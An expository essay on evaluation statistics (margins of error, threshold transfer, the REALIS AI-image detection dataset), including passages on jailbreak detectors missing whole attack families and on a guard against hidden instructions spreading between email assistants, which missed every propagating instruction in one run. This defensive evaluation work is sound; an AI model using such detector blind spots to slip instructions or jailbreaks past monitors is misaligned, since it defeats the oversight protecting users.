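Researchers had compared classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so repeated selection could have made the test useless. To check this, Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new. If researchers had only fitted their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images rather than to repeated use of the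 test.

This is good evidence that a public leaderboard can still rank models reliably after years of use, but it is weak evidence about a validation set of 100 items. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 0.2 points, compared with 4 points for 100 items, and picking the highest score is much less likely to reward luck.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives model similarity as another reason. Similar models tend to err on the same images, so their scores rise and fall together. If the ten models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected excess would fall from about 6 points to a little over 4. The paper also cites evidence that a large number of classes protects a benchmark, a protection that a yes-or-no test lacks.

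After a choice on a small validation set, the winner therefore needs a fresh measurement on the test set.

### Another look at VLM-RobustBench

VLM-RobustBench, which compares models on clean images and 133 transformed conditions, has a stated sample of 532 questions from MMMU-Pro. If 10% of the results change between clean and transformed images, and the changes nearly cancel, the 95% margin on the drop is

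$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{532}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

The actual share is usually lower. The table below uses the average flip rates from the benchmark's appendix. The margins are new calculations using the paired formula, not figures from Saxena and colleagues. The last column uses 324 questions because that total fits the published MMMU-Pro scores.

| Severity on MMMU-Pro | Results that change | Average drop | Margin, 532 questions | Margin, 324 questions |
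|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.9% | 0.4 points | ±1.7 | ±2.2 |
| Mid | 5.5% | 0.9 points | ±2.0 | ±2.6 |
| High | 7.3% | 1.7 points | ±2.3 | ±2.9 |

These margins apply to one model in one condition. At every severity, the typical drop is smaller than its margin. On MMBench, which has 869 questions and shows larger drops, the average high-severity drop is 4.6 points, which exceeds its margin of ±1.9.

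#### Tiers and rankings

Saxena and colleagues sort the conditions into four tiers by the size of the drop: "benign" (up to 1 point), "mild" (1 to 3), "moderate" (3 to 10), and "catastrophic" (above 10). The 1-point boundary is too fine for the MMMU-Pro data. At the average low-severity flip rate, a change with no true effect has about an 11% chance of falling outside the benign tier with 532 questions, and 16% with 324.

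Nine models with 42 low-severity changes each give 378 results, so chance alone could push about 40 to 60 of them out of the benign tier. Saxena and colleagues count 102 outside it. Some of these must reflect real harm, but many may not. (The estimate of 40 to 60 is probably too high, because harmless changes flip fewer answers than the average change does.)

Rankings within a model are even less certain. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the third and fourth most harmful low-severity changes lowered its score by 0.6 and 0.3 points, which are net losses of two questions and one question out of 324. The ranking of MMMU-Pro subjects by average loss, with art first at 4.75 points, is also uncertain. Even 532 questions spread over 30 subjects give only about 18 per subject, and the results from testing the same questions in 133 conditions aren't independent.

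The published trends with model size are weaker still. The test includes only two models from the Molmo2 family, so a straight line relating the loss to model size fits them perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1.00, whatever their losses are.

#### Worst cases

Reporting the largest of many drops introduces the same bias as picking the best of ten models. If all 42 low-severity changes were harmless and their results independent, the largest measured drop would still average about 1.9 points with 532 questions, or 2.4 with 324. The worst low-severity drops reported on MMMU-Pro range from 2.8 to 9.0 points, so noise could explain most of the 2.8-point drop but not most of the 9.0-point drop.

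The worst case over all 133 conditions is more exposed to this bias. For Molmo2-8B, whose results change in about 4.9% of cases, noise alone would produce a worst drop of about 2.5 points with 532 questions or 3.2 with 324. The reported worst drop is 5.6 points, so some of the loss is probably real, but its size is doubtful. These estimates are rough because the 133 drops share the same questions and clean run and so aren't independent.

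The main findings are much more reliable. Enlarging images by a factor of six lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's MMBench score by 30.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. It was also the most harmful condition on MMBench for every model, which would be very unlikely if the order were due to noise. Mild glass blur had a smaller effect, but it was the most harmful low-severity change for all nine models on MMMU-Pro and for eight of the nine on MMBench. The two benchmarks use different images, so an unlucky sample of images can't easily explain both results.

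Severity reversals occurred in 56% of cases on MMMU-Pro and are harder to interpret. If severity had no effect and there were no ties, 83% of cases would show a reversal, because five of the six possible orders count as one. The observed rate is lower, so severity matters on average. But with drops of about 1 point and margins of error of 2 points or more, many reversals would occur even if every model got steadily worse as severity rose.

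An evaluator who wants to search many conditions can use wider intervals. Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval so that all of them together reach 95%. For 133 conditions, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.55, so the average high-severity margin with 532 questions grows from 2.3 to about 4.1 points. The evaluator can also split the base images in two, find the worst condition on one half, and measure its drop on the other. The second measurement avoids the selection bias, but its margin is about 40% wider because it uses half as many images.

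## Does a threshold chosen on clean data hold on other data?

An evaluator with thousands of sharp photographs can set a threshold that gives a false-positive rate (FPR) very close to 5% on sharp photographs. The same threshold may give an FPR of 1% or 40% on blurred photographs. When a detector does worse in use than in validation, the right fix depends on the cause.

A threshold may not hold on new data if it was set with too few calibration items, the labelled examples used to choose it. With 200 negatives and a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the true FPR can easily be between 2.4% and 8.4%, even if all later images come from the same source as the calibration items.

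If only prevalence changes, so that dogs become rarer but look the same as before, precision falls and the FPR stays the same. A threshold chosen for an FPR of 5% therefore still gives 5%, but one chosen for a precision of 90% now gives less than 90%.

Negatives or positives from the new source may score higher or lower than those from the old source. Adding more calibration items from the old source doesn't help.

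In this invented sketch of changed scores, each row shows how a detector's scores for 100 pictures are spread, and the threshold is 0.4:

| Pictures | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, no dog | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp, dog | 0 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Night, no dog | 0 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Night, dog | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Thermal, no dog | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
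| Thermal, dog | 55 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On sharp pictures, the FPR is 5% and recall is 95%. At night, all the scores move up by one band, so the FPR rises to 40%. The AUROC stays at 0.985 (counting pictures in the same band as ties) because the scores for dogs rise along with the rest. Raising the threshold to 0.6 restores the original error rates. On thermal images, the FPR is still 5%, but recall is 10% and the AUROC is 0.53, so no threshold would work well. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure like the one at night *threshold shift* and one like the thermal case *ranking collapse*.

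A threshold can fail on images from a new source even when the detector's scores still separate real images from generated ones. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, took existing detectors of AI-generated images and changed only their thresholds, using 100 labelled images from the new source. The average accuracy of RINE, a detector built on CLIP, rose from 81.8% to 97.9% across eight image generators. On GLIDE, one of the eight, it rose from 53.2% to 97.3%.

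Some of the accuracy that detectors lose on corrupted images is also due to threshold shift. In the same tests, JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of an older detector, CNNSpot, by 7.7 points with its default threshold but only 0.8 points with recalibrated thresholds. But CNNSpot couldn't tell real images from those of another generator, BigGAN, and its accuracy stayed near 50% after recalibration. A version of recalibration that needs no labels lowered that accuracy to 38.1%.

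### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested threshold transfer on text, using detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce something it would otherwise refuse. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed. For MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, the FPR on ToxicChat was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

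The FPR was this high because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, not because the calibration set was small. With a set that size, chance alone would rarely push the measured FPR above about 9%, and when the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly.

MTK's design may be part of the reason. It compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, 300 of which also come from Dolly, so the calibration prompts were unusually similar to the bank. An image detector calibrated on spare photographs from its own training collection would have the same problem. A simple detector with no reference bank, which only measures how improbable the wording is, still had FPRs of 12.2% to 17.4%, so the bank isn't the whole explanation.

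Recalibrating MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered its false positive rate on the 500 separate prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average recall across twelve attack families also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier recall had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

For some families, the threshold caught very few attacks. MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks in one family, SAA, on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3, although its AUROC for them was 0.942 and 0.918. The Llama-2 AUROC means that an average of 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher than an SAA prompt. MTK therefore ranked SAA prompts well, but most of them scored just below the threshold, which flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. A threshold that flagged 7.6% would have caught them all. On Llama-3, an average of 8.2% of harmless prompts scored higher than an SAA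 prompt, but the threshold flagged only 3.2%, so SAA prompts generally fell well below it.

All of this evidence concerns text prompts. It is a reason to check an image detector's threshold, but it doesn't show how far off that threshold will be.

### Moving a threshold between image benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test on requests that combine an image with text. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and unsafe if the food is spoiled. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to flag unsafe requests to two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B.

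Within a single benchmark, thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) gave rates of 2.2% to 6.7% on unseen images. The researchers had 264 to 343 harmless calibration examples, so sampling error could account for most of that spread. When they moved the probes and thresholds from VSCBench to MSSBench, the FPR ranged from 1.7% to 13.6%, depending on the model and layer. In the other direction, it ranged from 55.0% to 79.5%. Someone who had tested only the first direction might have concluded that the thresholds transfer fairly well.

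Recalibration brought the FPR to between 4.2% and 5.1%, but the researchers used the same harmless examples to set the threshold and to measure the FPR, so this doesn't show what FPR users would see. Recall was only 6.4% to 14.4%, and even the best threshold chosen using the test labels gave a recall of at most 14.8%. The AUROC of the transferred probes was between 0.48 and 0.67, so recall was low mostly because the probes no longer reliably ranked harmful examples above harmless ones.

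Zhang and colleagues report recall of 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the target benchmark. The top of that range is inflated because it comes from a split in which the same photographs appeared in both training and test data. On unseen images, such probes reached 29.9% to 41.3%, still at least twice the recall of the transferred probes.

A threshold can also fail on harmless inputs of a new kind. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines a detector that learned what harmless inputs look like from one VLM benchmark, MM-Vet. Its scores averaged 0.099 for other harmless items from MM-Vet, 0.158 for malicious inputs, and 0.166 for harmless questions about medical images. A threshold set between the first two averages would probably flag many of the medical questions as malicious.

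A test that takes all its safe items from one source can't show whether a threshold holds on other data. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets its detector's threshold on about 100 safe items from MM-Vet2 and draws its safe test items from the same collection, so its results describe how well the detector separates attacks from MM-Vet2 questions.

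### No false alarms in 192 replies

A calibration set can also be smaller than it looks. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a program that guards email assistants against hidden instructions that spread from one assistant's reply to the next. It flags replies that share too much text with earlier emails. Two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, each wrote 192 harmless replies for calibration and another 192 for the test. Some tasks legitimately called for a quotation or reuse of a template.

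Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score. Neither model's calibration replies caused a false alarm. The test replies caused 15 false alarms for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%).

Zero false alarms in 192 independent replies would put the FPR below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, provided that the test replies came from the same distribution. Neither condition is safe here. The calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, with eight source emails for each. If the replies to one template either all cause alarms or all don't, there are really 24 independent items, and the upper limit becomes

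$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 11.7\%$$

Shared templates could explain Luna's result, since two unlucky templates could produce 15 alarms. They can't plausibly explain Sol's 35.9%, so the scores must have shifted as well. The test used both new templates and new formats for the source emails, and Xiao notes that the experiment can't separate their effects.

In an earlier run, Xiao used the same three templates for calibration and test and changed only the emails. The calibrated threshold of 0.99998 held in the sense that it gave no false alarms in the test, but DonkeyRail also missed all 13 of Luna's replies that passed on a working instruction. In the later run, it caught 1 of 19 at the calibrated threshold, compared with 11 at its default threshold.

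With images, the equivalent mistake is to calibrate on eight frames from each of 24 videos and count 192 negatives.

### What reweighting can repair

Collecting new labels is expensive, so correcting a threshold by reweighting the old ones would be useful. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested this on models that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. A statistical test on labelled calibration items certifies that at least 90% of the answers given are correct, but only for data from the same distribution as those items. In the experiment on changed data, a text classifier sorted users' requests by intent, and some requests fitted none of its categories.

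When the researchers raised the share of these out-of-scope requests to 30%, the old threshold's precision was only 75.3%. Changed prevalence can be corrected by giving each calibration item of class $y$ the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{calibration}}(y)}$$

If dogs make up 10% of the calibration pictures but 1% of the new ones, each dog picture gets a weight of 0.1 and every other picture a weight of 1.1. When the researchers knew the true shares, this kind of weighting raised precision to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the shares, the model answered 68.7% of requests with a precision of 86.7%, below the target.

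The correction assumes that items within a class behave as before. To break that assumption, Priye and colleagues kept the requests the same and changed some of the classifier's confident correct answers to errors. Because the frequency of each input did not change, comparing old and new inputs gives no reason to change any weight.

Only recalibrating on fresh labels helped. When 5% of the confident correct answers were turned into errors, recalibration restored precision to 91.3%, with the model answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed the test in any run. The design made this nearly inevitable, since precision can't be much above 90% if one in ten confident answers is wrong. When only 2.5% of those answers became errors, monitoring raised an alarm within 2,000 checks just 11.3% of the time.

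Blur can break the same assumption, because the model may score blurred photos of dogs differently from sharp ones. If it does, reweighting a set of sharp photos by prevalence won't fix the threshold.

### Frozen and recalibrated results

The evaluator should choose the threshold on clean validation data, freeze it, and report the realised FPR and recall for each condition. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) follows this procedure, applying the validation threshold unchanged to images from a generator the detectors hadn't seen. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated music, freezes a threshold set for an FPR of at most 5% and reports AUROC separately, so that a lucky threshold doesn't make a detector's scores look better than they are.

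Recalibrated results belong in separate columns, along with the number of labelled items used for recalibration. The evaluator should measure them on other items from the same condition. The frozen figures show the performance users get if they install the detector and change nothing, while the recalibrated figures show what they could get by first labelling some of their own images. If the gap is large, users who can collect labels could get much better results than users who can't.

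*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) picks the threshold that best separates real from generated images in the evaluation data itself, so a user could match its accuracy only by already knowing which images are generated.

Separate thresholds for different conditions still count as frozen if the evaluator sets them in advance. *SALLIE* (2026), which describes an attack detector, compares one threshold shared by text and images with a separate threshold for each. In the version built on Gemma-4, separate thresholds raised F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98. They need the same checking as any other threshold, since another version met an FPR limit of 0.1% in validation but had an FPR of 6% on test prompts. The system also has to select the right threshold for each input. It can always determine whether an input contains an image, but to use a special threshold for blurred photographs it must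 first detect blur, and its detection errors will affect the realised FPR and recall.

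## What does one large test with clean, transformed and hard images find?

REALIS, a dataset from September 2026, combines clean images, transformed copies and hard examples in one test. The task is to tell AI-generated images (the positives) from photographs (the negatives). The dataset has 1.43 million images, with fakes from 42 text-to-image generators. Its developers tested 21 conventional detectors, which are models built for this task, and 18 VLMs *zero-shot*, meaning without training them for it. The developers are anonymous because their preprint is under review. They have released only part of the data so far, so outsiders can't yet repeat all the measurements.

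### Cues that have nothing to do with generation

A detector can score well on a badly built test even if its answers are based only on what an image shows, not on how it was made. For example, if the photographs are holiday snapshots and the generated images show dragons and neon cities, because people often ask generators for those, a detector that flags dragons would score well but be useless against a fake press photograph.

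To keep subject matter from revealing which images were generated, the developers derived every prompt from a photograph. A VLM described the photograph in detail, and a language model cut the description down to a prompt of about 35 to 50 words. Three or four randomly chosen generators then received the prompt, so the snapshot of a brown dog on a lawn would get three or four generated counterparts with the same subject. Every generator received the same wording, because tuning the prompts to each one would have made it hard to separate the generator's effect from the prompt's. This produced about 8.4 million images from 2.96 million prompts.

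Image quality and processing can also separate the classes. In GenImage, an older dataset for the same task, the photographs are JPEG files. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) re-encoded both classes at the same JPEG quality. One version of a detector had seemed to gain 0.022 in AUROC as compression got stronger, and the re-encoding halved that gain.

The REALIS developers applied the same limits on brightness, complexity, fine detail and shape to photographs and generated images, and based most of these limits on the range found in photographs. Only the generated images had to pass a further check, in which a VLM scored four aspects of quality from 1 to 10 and the developers discarded any image with a score below 6.5. This removes botched images, but checking only one class can also create a new difference between the two, for example if it leaves the generated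 images tidier than the photographs. About 4.2 million of 10.6 million images remained after all the filters.

The last cue is memory of a scene from training. If the photograph of the dog were in the training data and its generated counterparts were in the test data, a detector could benefit from having seen nearly the same scene. The developers therefore kept each photograph and all its counterparts in one split, for the same reason that a blurred copy belongs in the same split as its original.

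Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, had used a similar design for a public competition. They also matched the photographs and generated images on resolution and JPEG quality. The validation and test data never included both a photograph and its generated counterpart, so entrants couldn't gain by comparing the two.

### Hard images chosen by density

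REALIS-Expert, the hard part of REALIS, has about 130,000 images. The developers looked for images whose general properties don't show which class they belong to. They didn't select images that existing detectors get wrong, because that would have put those detectors at a disadvantage.

They first reduced each image to 12 numbers, which summarise its CLIP vector, the objects in it, its type of content, and measures such as brightness and noise. These numbers place the image in a 12-dimensional space. If an image has many photographs near it and few generated images, its properties suggest that it is a photograph. The developers kept only images for which the two classes are about equally dense:

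$$\left| \log \frac{\hat{p}_{\text{real}}(x)}{\hat{p}_{\text{gen}}(x)} \right| \leq 0.5$$

Here $\hat{p}_{\text{real}}(x)$ is the estimated density of photographs around image $x$, and $\hat{p}_{\text{gen}}(x)$ is the estimated density of generated images around it. Each estimate comes from the distance between $x$ and its $k$-th nearest neighbour in that class, and a shorter distance means a higher density.

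With natural logarithms, the limit of 0.5 keeps the density ratio between 0.61 and 1.65. If the two classes are equally common, the probability that an image is a photograph, given its 12 numbers, is then between 38% and 62%. A classifier that used only these numbers would be right at most about 62% of the time. A detector that picks up finer traces of generation in the pixels can still do better.

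The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the two neighbour distances, which can decide whether an image is included. In 12 dimensions, density depends on the twelfth power of distance, so the limit corresponds to a difference of only about 4% between those distances, after allowing for the different numbers of images.

The developers tracked the average AUROC of several pretrained detectors as they narrowed the pool:

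| Images remaining | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Filtered pool | 0.826 |
| Both classes about equally dense | 0.809 |
| Strongest generators only | 0.723 |
| VLM quality scores of at least 8 | 0.716 |

Density matching accounts for 0.017 of the total fall of 0.110, and the restriction to strong generators for 0.086. Applying the steps in another order might divide the fall differently, but REALIS-Expert seems hard mainly because its fakes come from newer and better generators. Density was also only weakly correlated with errors on individual images. The strongest reported correlation was −0.15, for a detector called UFD.

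Detector results had some influence on the dataset. The developers left out an older family of generators because its models couldn't follow detailed prompts and most detectors recognised their images almost perfectly. But the developers didn't use any detector's predictions to choose individual hard images, so future detectors won't be tested on a set built around the weaknesses of earlier ones. Gushchin and colleagues, by contrast, used their own detectors to find the most damaging distortions for the competition, which may make their test especially hard for similar detectors.

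### Several transformations in a row

An image that circulates online may go through cropping, resizing and several rounds of compression. REALIS imitates this with chains of transformations. The appendix lists 34 in ten groups, including blur, noise, colour changes and compression. (The main text counts 35, probably because it includes the watermark described below.) For each image, the software:

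1. picks between one and five groups, with each number equally likely
2. picks one transformation from each group and one of five strengths for it
3. applies the transformations in sequence
4. adds an invisible watermark with a probability of 35%
5. shrinks the image to between 30% and 80% of its size with a probability of 75%
6. saves the result as a high-quality JPEG and records the whole chain.

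The settings are harsh. The two highest strengths make up 48% of the draws, and even the weakest JPEG setting, a quality of 45, compresses images more than the middle setting of 50 in VLM-RobustBench. Shot noise, which looks like the grain in photos taken in poor light, lowers structural similarity to the original (1 for identical images) to 0.36 at the weakest setting and 0.13 at the strongest.

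A generated image is still generated after it is transformed, so the original labels mostly stay correct. Neural compression is a borderline case because a neural network reconstructs the picture from a compact code. Conventional detectors flagged more photographs as generated after neural compression, perhaps because the codec leaves traces like a generator's.

Two of the transformations are optimised attacks, with limits of 4/255 to 12/255. They target CLIP and a small classifier rather than the detectors under test, so they don't test direct attacks on those detectors.

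The chains of transformations make it hard to isolate the effect of any one. An image with glass blur has undergone an average of 2.7 other listed transformations, and has usually been shrunk too. Probably only about 3% of images have just one listed transformation and no watermark or shrinking. That is about 115 images per transformation among the 120,000 hard images from photographs and open generators.

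Comparing transformations is still informative because the software picks the rest of the chain at random. Glass blur, shot noise and repeated compression with mixed formats were associated with the largest losses, and changes in brightness and contrast with small ones. Mild glass blur was also unusually harmful in VLM-RobustBench. However, an evaluator would have to apply glass blur by itself to measure how much loss it causes.

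These chains are also simulated. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) earlier tested 17 detectors and ten VLMs on images that had passed through real sharing platforms or been recaptured from a screen. It reports accuracy separately for photographs and generated images, so readers can see both kinds of error.

### Most VLMs end up close to guessing

On the hard clean images, the median AUROC of the 18 VLMs was 0.625. On the processed versions it was 0.538, where guessing would give 0.5. Every one of the 18 did worse after processing. Here are three of them with two conventional detectors, each before and after training on REALIS:

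| Detector | Hard images, clean | Hard images, processed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.734 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.706 | 0.555 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.705 | 0.622 |
| RINE, as published | 0.547 | 0.443 |
| RINE, trained on REALIS | 0.851 | 0.634 |
| UFD, as published | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| UFD, trained on REALIS | 0.823 | 0.752 |

Qwen3-VL 235B was the best VLM on clean images, but processing the images removed about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Gemma-4 31B lost 40% of its advantage and was the best VLM on processed images, so choosing a VLM by its clean score would have meant choosing the wrong one for those images. Gemma also beat every conventional detector that hadn't been trained on REALIS, the best of which scored 0.550.

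RINE had an AUROC of 0.973 on GenImage but only 0.443 on processed hard images, so a high score on an older benchmark does not guarantee good performance on harder images. Training on REALIS helped a lot, but the training images came from the same photograph collection and prompting method as the test images, so the trained detectors may do less well on fakes from other sources.

Extended reasoning didn't help either of the two models tested with and without it. On clean hard images, it lowered AUROC from 0.706 to 0.613 for Qwen3-VL 8B and from 0.688 to 0.636 for the 30B model. This may be because reasoning pushes the answer probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves little information for ranking the images.

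A smaller experiment on 10,000 validation images varied the strength of the chains. The average AUROC of the VLMs fell from about 0.84 on clean images to 0.71 at the weakest setting and 0.68 at the strongest, so even the weakest chains caused most of the drop. Some predictions were missing at the strongest setting, so the 0.68 may be based on a slightly different set of images.

Processing also changed which mistakes the detectors made. At a threshold of 0.5, conventional detectors generally missed more fakes and flagged more real photographs as fake. With every group of transformations, the VLMs also flagged more real photographs but missed fewer fakes. They had become more likely to label any image as generated, and worse at separating the two classes. An evaluator who measured only recall would have wrongly concluded that blur and compression improve VLMs.

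This finding rests on few models. The developers refer to "the VLM" in the singular when they describe it, and according to the appendix, four of the 14 detectors compared are VLMs. They chose these detectors for their performance on unprocessed images, so the 14 VLMs left out, which are mostly weaker, may not show the same shift.

### What detectors catch at a threshold of 0.5

The developers also report that, at the default threshold of 0.5, the conventional detectors trained on REALIS had an average recall of 69.3% on the ordinary test images and 44.7% on the hard ones, while the average FPR stayed near 16%. The detectors gave the hard fakes lower scores, and the steady FPR makes it unlikely that they simply scored all images lower.

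The average FPR conceals very large differences between detectors. Three detectors flagged fewer than 1% of photographs, while EFFORT flagged between 52% and 59%, depending on the split. DMID, one of those three, had an AUROC of about 0.92 on images from one version of the generator FLUX.1 but caught only 35% of them. LASTED, another of the three, had an AUROC of 0.81 on the hard images but a recall of 12%, because it scored nearly all images of both classes below 0.5. Both detectors' scores separate real from generated images much better than their decisions at this threshold suggest.

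F1 doesn't sort this out. The developers weighted the two classes equally, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + \text{FPR}}$$

where $R$ is recall. EFFORT came second on the hard images with an F1 of 0.68, despite an FPR of 59%. Flagging every image would score 0.67, and DMID scored only 0.63.

Solving the formula for recall gives roughly 82% for EFFORT and 46% for DMID. If one image in a hundred were generated, about 1.4% of EFFORT's flags would be correct, compared with at least 32% of DMID's. DMID would therefore be far more useful for checking a stream of mostly genuine photographs, despite its lower F1.

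These comparisons use an untuned threshold of 0.5, so they don't show which detector is best at a given FPR. The developers could have measured that by using REALIS's 50,000 validation photographs to set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 5%, with a sampling error of about 0.2 points either way. The stable average FPR suggests that these thresholds might keep the FPR near 5% on the clean hard photographs, but they would need checking on processed ones.

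Even among clean images, a single threshold can produce different error rates for different kinds of picture. The developers divided the hard images into five groups by an automatic score for visual appeal and averaged the results of 16 detectors, including some VLMs. The AUROC was almost the same for the least and most appealing images once each generator had equal weight. But from the least to the most appealing group, the FPR rose from 8.8% to 16.0%, and the share of missed fakes fell from 58.4% to 45.0%. Appealing images, both real and fake, got higher detector scores, so a good photographer's real pictures would be wrongly flagged as fake more often than a bad photographer's.

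*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between ranking and decisions in a separate test of 36 detectors, including commercial services and seven zero-shot VLMs. Some detectors had a high AUROC but made poor decisions at their default threshold of 0.5. The test has only 100 images, of which 21 are real. A detector with no false alarms on those 21 could still have an FPR of up to 13%, so the test is better evidence that the gap exists than that any single detector's score is accurate.

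### Other generators and other tasks

The number of generators limits the evidence more than the number of images does. AUROC, averaged over types of content, differed by about 0.31 between the easiest and hardest of the seven open generators in REALIS-Expert. It differed by only 0.05 between types of content when averaged over generators. If the seven were a random sample of new generators, the differences between them would put a 95% margin of roughly ±0.1 on their average AUROC, however many images each one supplied.

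A generator's absence from the training data does not necessarily make its images hard to detect. On the ordinary test images, the average AUROC was 0.865 for generators that the detectors had trained on and 0.853 for the others. To measure how well a detector works on new generators, evaluators should therefore test several and report each result separately.

An overall average can also make a factor look like a cause when it isn't. When the developers pooled all seven generators, AUROC rose from 0.73 for the least noisy images to 0.81 for the noisiest, because the noisier groups contained more images from generators that are easy to detect. When they weighted each generator equally, AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781.

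The task is also unusual because detecting generated images may depend on faint traces that blur and compression erase, while a dog usually remains visible in a blurred photograph. In VLM-RobustBench, single high-severity changes to images lowered VLMs' scores on ordinary MMBench questions by an average of 4.6 points. The collapse on REALIS is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would answer questions about what a processed image shows.

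Even on the same task, other images can give a different picture. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, often as evidence for false claims, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. They tested eight general-purpose VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and ten conventional detectors:

| Group | Average recall | Average FPR |
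|---|---|---|
| General-purpose VLMs | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Conventional detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% |

The VLMs mostly missed fakes and raised few false alarms, unlike the VLMs tested on processed REALIS images. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 40.5% of the fakes and flagged 1.7% of the photographs as fake. The two tests used different models, prompts and images, so their results don't contradict each other, but VLMs don't always tend towards false alarms.

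Some of the VLMs' success came from material around the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues tested the file as it circulated and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered average recall by 12.8 points for the VLMs but raised it by 5.0 points for conventional detectors. On 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of generation, such as a watermark, and the text of the claim, the VLMs' recall fell by 44.8 points. On 35 posts where it removed neither, their recall rose by 1.1 points. Some models may also have been trained on the fakes or on news reports exposing them.
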